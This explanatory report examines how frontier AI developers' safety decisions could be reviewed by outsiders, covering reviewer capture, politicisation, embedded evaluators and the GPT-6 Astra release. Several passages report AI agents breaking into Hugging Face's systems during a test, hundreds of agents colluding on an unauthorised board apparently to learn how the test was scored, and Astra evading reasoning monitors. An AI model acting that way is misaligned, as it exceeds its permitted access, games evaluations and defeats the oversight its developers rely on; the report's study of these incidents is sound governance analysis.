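# Outside review of AI companies' high-stakes decisions: choosing the reviewer, setting its standards and keeping it out of party politics

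## What would an outside body review, and what does it mean to politicise it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly make decisions in which an error could cause large-scale harm, for instance by giving anyone with an account a tool for attacking power grids or designing pathogens. Each company currently makes most of these decisions alone. It tests its own models, writes the rules on which test results call for which precautions (published in a document usually called a safety framework), and judges whether it has followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of these documents, concluded that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions.

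Outside review would bring a person or organisation from beyond the company into that process. The choice of reviewer matters a great deal, because one who needs the company's goodwill may go easy on it, and one who owes the job to a politician may reach the conclusions that politician wants.

### The decisions at issue

Six types of decision could come before an outside reviewer:

- training: whether to start, continue or enlarge a training run;
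- internal use: whether the company's own staff and automated systems may run a model before its release, which matters because harm can start there (in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face);
- release: whether to offer the model to the public at all;
- restriction: which users get which capabilities, and behind what safeguards;
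- pausing: whether to stop work already under way, and what would justify resuming it;
- changing the safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed its ability to control them.

A change to the framework alters the test that all the other decisions have to pass, but it gets far less attention than a release, which people tend to think of first.

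### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026 OpenAI faced all of these choices over one line of models, GPT-6 Astra. It was following its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

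On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later.

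The evidence for the Critical finding came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report OpenAI released with the model, describes a test in which Astra attacked a widely used browser while the company's experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working chain of exploits, but the experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the production defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a similar test on an operating system, it gained elevated privileges within 12 hours.

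Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI released the model with its cyber functions cut back. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported. Only a small group of testers got the advanced functions at first, with a programme for defenders planned for later. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems.

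An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person appoints the advisory group's members, may decide without the group's participation, and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* called this committee independent and named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, as its chair. But everyone with power over the decision held a position within the company's structure. The government had no formal role. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

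### Compliance, adequacy and incidents

An outsider could have looked at the Astra decision in three quite different ways.

A compliance reviewer would check whether OpenAI followed its own rules. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* defines such a review as an independent party assessing whether a company complies with its safety framework. The benefits it lists include better compliance and assurance for people inside and outside the company, and the drawbacks include security risks, expense and damage to reputation.

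The Astra case shows that reviewing compliance can be hard. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of any model at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. A reviewer would have to decide whether the company had "specified" a Critical standard by then. The reviewer would also have to decide whether the rule already applied on 7 August, when OpenAI could only say that it could not rule the threshold out. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI said it had treated models as over a threshold in that situation as a precaution. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to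 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of this proves a breach. A compliance reviewer would want the internal document that set the Critical standard, and would check its date first.

An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the rules and safeguards were good enough, regardless of how faithfully OpenAI followed them. An obvious place to start is the monitors, which depend partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did and sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also said Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions in the first place. Even if OpenAI had followed every rule, the reviewer would still need to judge how far the monitors can be relied on given these findings.

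A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows most clearly how compliance differs from adequacy. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the other developer. A compliance reviewer would check whether OpenAI had met those conditions, while an adequacy reviewer could object to the clause itself.

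An incident investigator reconstructs what happened and why after something has gone wrong. If Astra broke into a hospital's network next month, the investigator would establish who or what started the attack, which safeguard failed, what OpenAI's staff knew, and whether the release decision rested on evidence that turned out to be wrong. An investigator could already test OpenAI's claim that its ordinary production safeguards, which were not in force during the cyber test, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI bases this claim on its own retrospective testing.

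### Producing facts and analysing evidence

The skills a reviewer needs also depend on whether it generates new facts or analyses evidence that others have produced. Generating facts means attacking the model, probing the company's security or measuring what the model can do, while analysis means judging what the evidence supports. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who drew this distinction in a post on the forum LessWrong, finds it strange that well-known papers on AI auditing treat the two as one activity. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, with the company reporting the rest, so whoever analyses the whole case will usually be several steps removed from any particular test. He sees little use, for example, in having the organisation that makes the overall assessment employ the people who try to break into a company's network.

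In the Astra case, Irregular generated facts that an analyst would then have had to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI reported successful attacks on hardened software, while Irregular saw none on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, whereas Irregular worked in sealed environments without public internet. They may also have meant different things by "hardened". Reconciling these findings takes someone who can follow a long argument and find its weak point, but who need not be able to write an exploit.

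The two jobs are not completely separate, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes what it calls holistic review, in which an assessor traces the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion. The skills it lists as necessary include both experience with structured safety arguments and expertise in the relevant risk area, such as cyber defence. The Forum adds that reviewers who do no testing of their own cannot match hands-on attackers at finding new ways to break in. Shlegeris's own table of projects and proposals has two entries that combine both jobs: a risk report by the evaluation organisation METR, and a framework proposed by Brundage and colleagues. It seems that one organisation can do both, but that skill at one is poor evidence of skill at the other.

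Shlegeris sorts assessments along several more lines:

- whether the published conclusion rests on private facts that the report leaves out, which he calls "evidence-laundering" (he means no insult by it);
- whether an assessor marks a company down for withholding information or simply makes a best guess;
- whether the question concerns today's risk or the company's readiness for later risk;
- whether readers can compare companies with one another.

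Private evidence matters most to the question of politicisation, because a reader who already distrusts the reviewer cannot check its findings. OpenAI, for example, published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the full version would help attackers. An outsider who read the full version could tell the public little more than that the safeguards looked acceptable.

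### Three separate choices

Creating an independent body requires at least three decisions: who picks the reviewer, who writes the standard that the reviewer applies, and who acts on the result. For Astra, OpenAI filled all three roles. It arranged the outside tests and wrote the Preparedness Framework, and its leadership decided what the results meant for the release.

Different parties can make these choices. A company might pick its own reviewer from a regulator's list, and the reviewer might apply a technical institute's standard and report to a minister who can block a release. Each arrangement gives influence to different people. Even a fully independent reviewer can certify very little if the company wrote the standard, and a strict standard does not help much if nobody has to act when a company fails it.

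### Capture and politicisation

Capture means that a reviewer, or the body that oversees reviewers, comes to serve the companies it should be checking. This can happen without bribery. One reader of Shlegeris's post compared AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, according to the reader, stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because Enron was too big a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That is Redwood's view of its own independence, but it does show why capture depends on how much a reviewer stands to lose by displeasing the company.

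A review is politicised when the choice of reviewer, its standards, its findings or how others use them depend on party advantage, or when people widely believe they do. This happens, for example, when a government replaces a reviewer because the findings embarrass it, or when an opposition party demands an inquiry into a company because it is friendly with the governing party. Open parliamentary debate about how strict to be with AI companies is not politicisation, because such debate is part of parliament's job.

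A remedy for one of these problems can make the other worse. Having the government appoint the reviewer instead of the company reduces capture, because the reviewer depends less on the client, but it also gives whoever wins the next election influence over the reviewer. An administration that wants faster releases can appoint lenient reviewers, and one that has quarrelled with a company can send it harsh ones. The reader who brought up Enron made a similar point, calling regulation the obvious fix but adding that "governments are not clean either".

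Appointments could instead be left to technical experts to keep politicians out, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to, or hope to. Government appointment might not prevent capture by the companies either, since a company with influence over a minister also gains influence over the minister's appointees. A badly designed body could therefore be both politicised and captured.

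### Real bias and perceived bias

Bias is real if party or company interest has changed who does the review, what standard they use or what they find. One test is whether the finding would change if the evidence stayed the same but a different party were in power or a different company were under review. Perceived bias depends on what the audience believes, so it can differ from real bias. Half the country may distrust a scrupulous reviewer. It is arguably worse when most people trust a biased one, because nobody looks for the bias.

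Perception still matters, because a reviewer's findings work mainly by persuading people who cannot check them. Shlegeris gives an example that doesn't involve party politics. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. The rule was defensible, since companies that benefit from disclosing little will continue to do so, but the project lost credibility with people it presumably hoped to influence. Real and perceived politicisation also need different remedies. Secure terms of office may protect a reviewer from real pressure without convincing any sceptics. Publishing the evidence will convince some of them, but security limits how much can be published.

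### How much risk is acceptable

Even a competent, independent reviewer that everyone trusted could not settle every part of the Astra decision by measurement. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts can check those numbers and estimate how often further safeguards would catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. But competent people with the same data can disagree about whether the assistance that still gets through is tolerable, because that depends on how they weigh a small chance of a very large harm against the benefit to ordinary users and to defenders who want the tool now.

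OpenAI's own documents set two different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The two documents have different purposes, so their thresholds can differ without contradiction, but no experiment could show which is correct.

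Competition also calls for a judgement of this kind. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others with weak safeguards went on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The companies had different models, different evidence and perhaps a different appetite for risk. An outside body could establish how far the evidence explains their different positions. But someone with the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable would have to instruct it on that question. Without such an instruction, its members will apply their own preferences and present the result as a technical finding.

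## What has happened where the company picks its reviewer?

Frontier AI developers have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers, agreed with them on what the reviewers could examine, and kept some control over what the reviewers published. Until recently, the work usually took a few weeks, shortly before a model's release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collected companies' answers about their safety practices, one company reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was more than three weeks, and another reported more than two weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three kinds of work the company gave to outsiders: testing models for dangerous capabilities, reviewing OpenAI's own methods, and having specialists try real tasks from their fields.

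Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at this stage come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge by querying a finished product. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same level of access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same.

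### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the work of people who relied on them, and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review it. According to METR's list of its work, METR published that review on 28 October 2025, then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and part of a broader risk report in May. In October and November it published two more reviews, each covering one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

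Anthropic picked the reviewer each time and also wrote the document under review. METR accepts no compensation for this work, but it takes model access and free tokens (the units companies use to measure model use) from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

METR agreed with the 2025 report's main conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by the model was very low but not negligible, though it disputed some of the reasoning. It also admitted that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review, which limits how much weight its agreement deserves. METR was judging Anthropic's claims largely on information that Anthropic had supplied, so a company that hid something important might have received the same review.

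METR did more of its own testing for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

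Invited reviewers have still published unwelcome findings. In October 2026 METR reported on an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR to examine what the agents had done. METR assigned two employees and a contractor and took no payment, according to CNBC (2026). On 26 August METR, Redwood and OpenAI each published a report.

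The plan gave METR's team two days on OpenAI's premises. METR explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that there were gaps in the data behind earlier drafts, so OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data and run more experiments. OpenAI deserves some credit for this. But METR had no right to return, and if OpenAI had held it to the two days, METR would have had to publish with the gaps or not at all.

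METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

These findings can't have pleased OpenAI, so a company that picks its reviewer isn't guaranteed a gentle report. But candour was unusually easy here, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July and OpenAI had little to gain by keeping outsiders away from an event that was already public. A problem that only OpenAI's staff had noticed would be a harder test of whether the company would allow a candid review.

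METR's investigation also used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the California State Senate's website. METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, since CNBC reported that it had raised roughly $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

METR's choice of model is arguably a bigger worry than the money, because the model came from the same family as the attackers. If METR relied on it to read the agents' messages, as seems likely given the size of the record, then any tendency to overlook or excuse the behaviour of related models would have distorted the findings.

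### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

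METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' permanent inspectors in the largest banks, though banks do not choose their inspectors.

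Other evaluators get less than METR. Anthropic has set up three tiers, and only METR is in the top one so far. In the bottom tier, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

Evaluators' funding also differs. CNBC reported that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds to try out elements of embedded evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, who test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Yet Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, and says they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, so the fee may not break this rule, but the people doing the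 work presumably hope the contract will be renewed. Anthropic has conceded that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, and thinks the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from government.

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster.

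METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This is what Shlegeris called "evidence-laundering". Readers learn what METR concluded and roughly how much of the case is missing, but they cannot tell whether another competent reviewer would have interpreted the evidence differently.

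Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than October's press accounts had suggested. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just a few kinds. METR may have done the work under separate terms. Either way, a promise that the reviewer can publish without the company's approval means much less when the company can still remove the evidence.

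### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that examines the internal workings of models). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the main terms from the announcement. OpenAI chose all four assessors and agreed a separate subject with each, all concerning alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend). The agreements with Apollo and METR also cover checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training.

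| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
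| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Internals of models, examined by its researchers inside OpenAI | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. It had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, but the first phase covers only that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on agreement about its scope.

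Transluce set out its terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff take no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

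Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce takes disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings without redactions, so it will have an account that OpenAI's managers have not edited, but the committee is itself part of OpenAI's governance.

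Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish anything about such models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in one of them, the committee will hear about it but the public won't. Transluce can tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but the ban still withholds a good deal, because the Hugging Face attack began during internal use.

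Goodfire's role is harder to describe as review. Its work will help OpenAI's researchers make models safer, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

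### How Apollo's terms would work

Apollo has six people working on its four-month assessment, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

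Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitor stopped working for two weeks while staff were using a new model internally. The outage would matter a great deal to the third and fourth claims, because a broken monitor records no attempts at subversion.

Apollo may not be able to talk to the engineer. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, another summary of TechCrunch. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story from NPR, reported that if an employee outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an engineer outside the group could not raise the matter discreetly.

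Even if the conversation takes place, the terms that Mowshowitz quoted allow Apollo to use information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer can misremember, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before it appears in print, but requiring attestation also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about itself. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

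Apollo would next look for independent proof, such as the monitor's records. Those records may fall outside the models and periods Apollo and OpenAI agreed on. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

If Apollo found the records and put them in its report, OpenAI could request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding looked bad. This rule is hard to apply because most embarrassing facts about an unreleased model are also confidential, so OpenAI could usually give confidentiality as its reason.

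At worst, the public would read that Apollo had lower confidence in two of its four conclusions because OpenAI had not attested to something or had removed some evidence. Apollo regards its right to explain such limits as essential. Readers would learn something about OpenAI from a report full of such explanations, which is better than silence, but they would not learn that a monitor had failed.

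### Altman's pledge

In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

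Mowshowitz objected for a different reason. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he pointed out that none of the four projects, which were studies of its models, would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even perfect access to the largest training run would not show whether the release of Astra had followed the Preparedness Framework.

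OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that the company also linked the programme to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised outside assessment of their safety controls.

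The critics have the stronger argument about what Altman promised. Even Transluce, which has reason to speak well of its own project, wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI is right that standards do not exist, and Anthropic has said the same. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access under the same uncertainty, so the lack of standards cannot explain the whole difference in access.

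It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it slowly. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more models and including information on how test results affect release decisions. This would bring Transluce much closer to those decisions, though the details are not final. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes did not say where he made the remark. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI narrowed the work after Apollo had already accepted much less than the employee-equivalent access it had called for in September.

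### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety while it was still negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

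Both accounts could describe the same conduct. An employee who speaks frankly to an evaluator may well break a confidentiality rule. Whether the dismissal is then fair depends on what the employee disclosed and what the rule allowed, neither of which is public.

Whoever is right in the dispute, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over the handling of information will probably hesitate to volunteer any to Apollo. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though he is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had told him. Embedded evaluators depend on employees volunteering information, because an outsider with six weeks or four months does not know which questions to ask.

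In Mowshowitz's account, Balesni also recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

### Reviewers who need no invitation

Some reviewers avoid these negotiations by relying on what is public. METR sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Others rate the companies rather than the models.

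The best known of these ratings is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. No company could remove its grade or the reasons for it. AI Lab Watch, the project that gave Google a poor mark for security, was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, and was equally free to publish its findings.

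The drawback of that freedom is that these projects don't know what happens inside the companies. A scorecard can record that a company claims to monitor its agents, but finding out how to get past the monitors took two people three weeks inside OpenAI. A rater who works from public evidence also has to decide what a company's silence means, as AI Lab Watch did with Google.

The Institute tried to close the gap by surveying companies about, for example, how long outside evaluators had access and whether they could publish without the company's approval. Companies can decline to answer, and the Institute has no way to check the answers it gets, so this part of the Index also depends on their cooperation. A rater can also be independent of the companies without being neutral. The Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so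 anyone who opposes a pause has reason to distrust its grades.

Prosecutors don't need a company's invitation either, and unlike raters they can demand documents. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, ITPro reported, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over what he called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Bonta is an elected Democrat, so OpenAI's defenders can attribute his conclusions to party interest, which they could not do with METR's.

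### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which has reviewed some of the company's decisions since 2020, is the longest-running outside review of this kind at a technology company. The board hears appeals over posts that Meta has removed from Facebook and Instagram or left up. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first four co-chairs and then selected the other early members with them. The first 20 members, announced in May 2020, included former judges, journalists, a former prime minister of Denmark and law professors of differing politics.

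Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022, so members do not depend on the company's approval for their next payment. Meta appointed the original trustees, but the board's charter bars them from removing a member because of a decision. None of the AI evaluators has this kind of protection from the company it reviews.

Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advice, though Meta must respond to them publicly. By the board's count, Meta has carried out or made progress on roughly three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for advice, but the count includes unfinished work and gives equal weight to a clearer notice to users and a change that costs Meta money.

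The board has also ruled on a decision that divided Americans by party. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension and told the company to reconsider the length. Facebook settled on two years. The board had judged whether Facebook followed a clear rule, and it let the company decide how long the suspension should last, a decision half the public would have blamed on whoever made it.

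The Oversight Board had the least influence when Meta changed the rules themselves, because it could order Meta to restore individual posts but had no power to delay a new policy. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, without first asking the board for an opinion. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and asked the company to assess the effects on human rights.

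## How much does it matter who picks and pays the reviewer?

METR takes no fee from the companies it reviews, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to invite it back. A reviewer in that position has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls the same incentive a key design flaw in recent proposals for private review, under which developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Almost all the evidence on how serious the flaw is comes from other industries.

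### The incentive to be lenient

In an invented example, a company decides each year whether to rehire its reviewer. The probability that it does so is 0.9 for a lenient reviewer, who gives it the benefit of the doubt, and 0.5 for a strict one, who reports every problem. Counting the first engagement, the lenient reviewer can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 engagements, and the strict reviewer 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If every engagement is equally profitable, the lenient reviewer can expect five times as much profit as the strict one.

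Nobody in this example has to be dishonest. If 100 reviewers are lenient by temperament and 100 are strict, about 73 of the lenient ones and 12 or 13 of the strict ones will still have their clients after three annual decisions. Newcomers will then learn the job mostly from lenient colleagues.

If somebody else assigns the reviewers and ignores what they found, both types have the same chance of returning, so the gap disappears. If that chance is 0.7, each expects about 3.3 engagements, and so does a reviewer who does no work at all. Taking the choice away from the company therefore removes a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't give reviewers any reason to be careful.

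### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of this reasoning comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. Despite these rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

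Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms of this kind. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

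- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them;
- auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for a proper audit and a small profit;
- staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

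These repeat readings, or back-checks, measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings could be checked. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was probably true in both groups.

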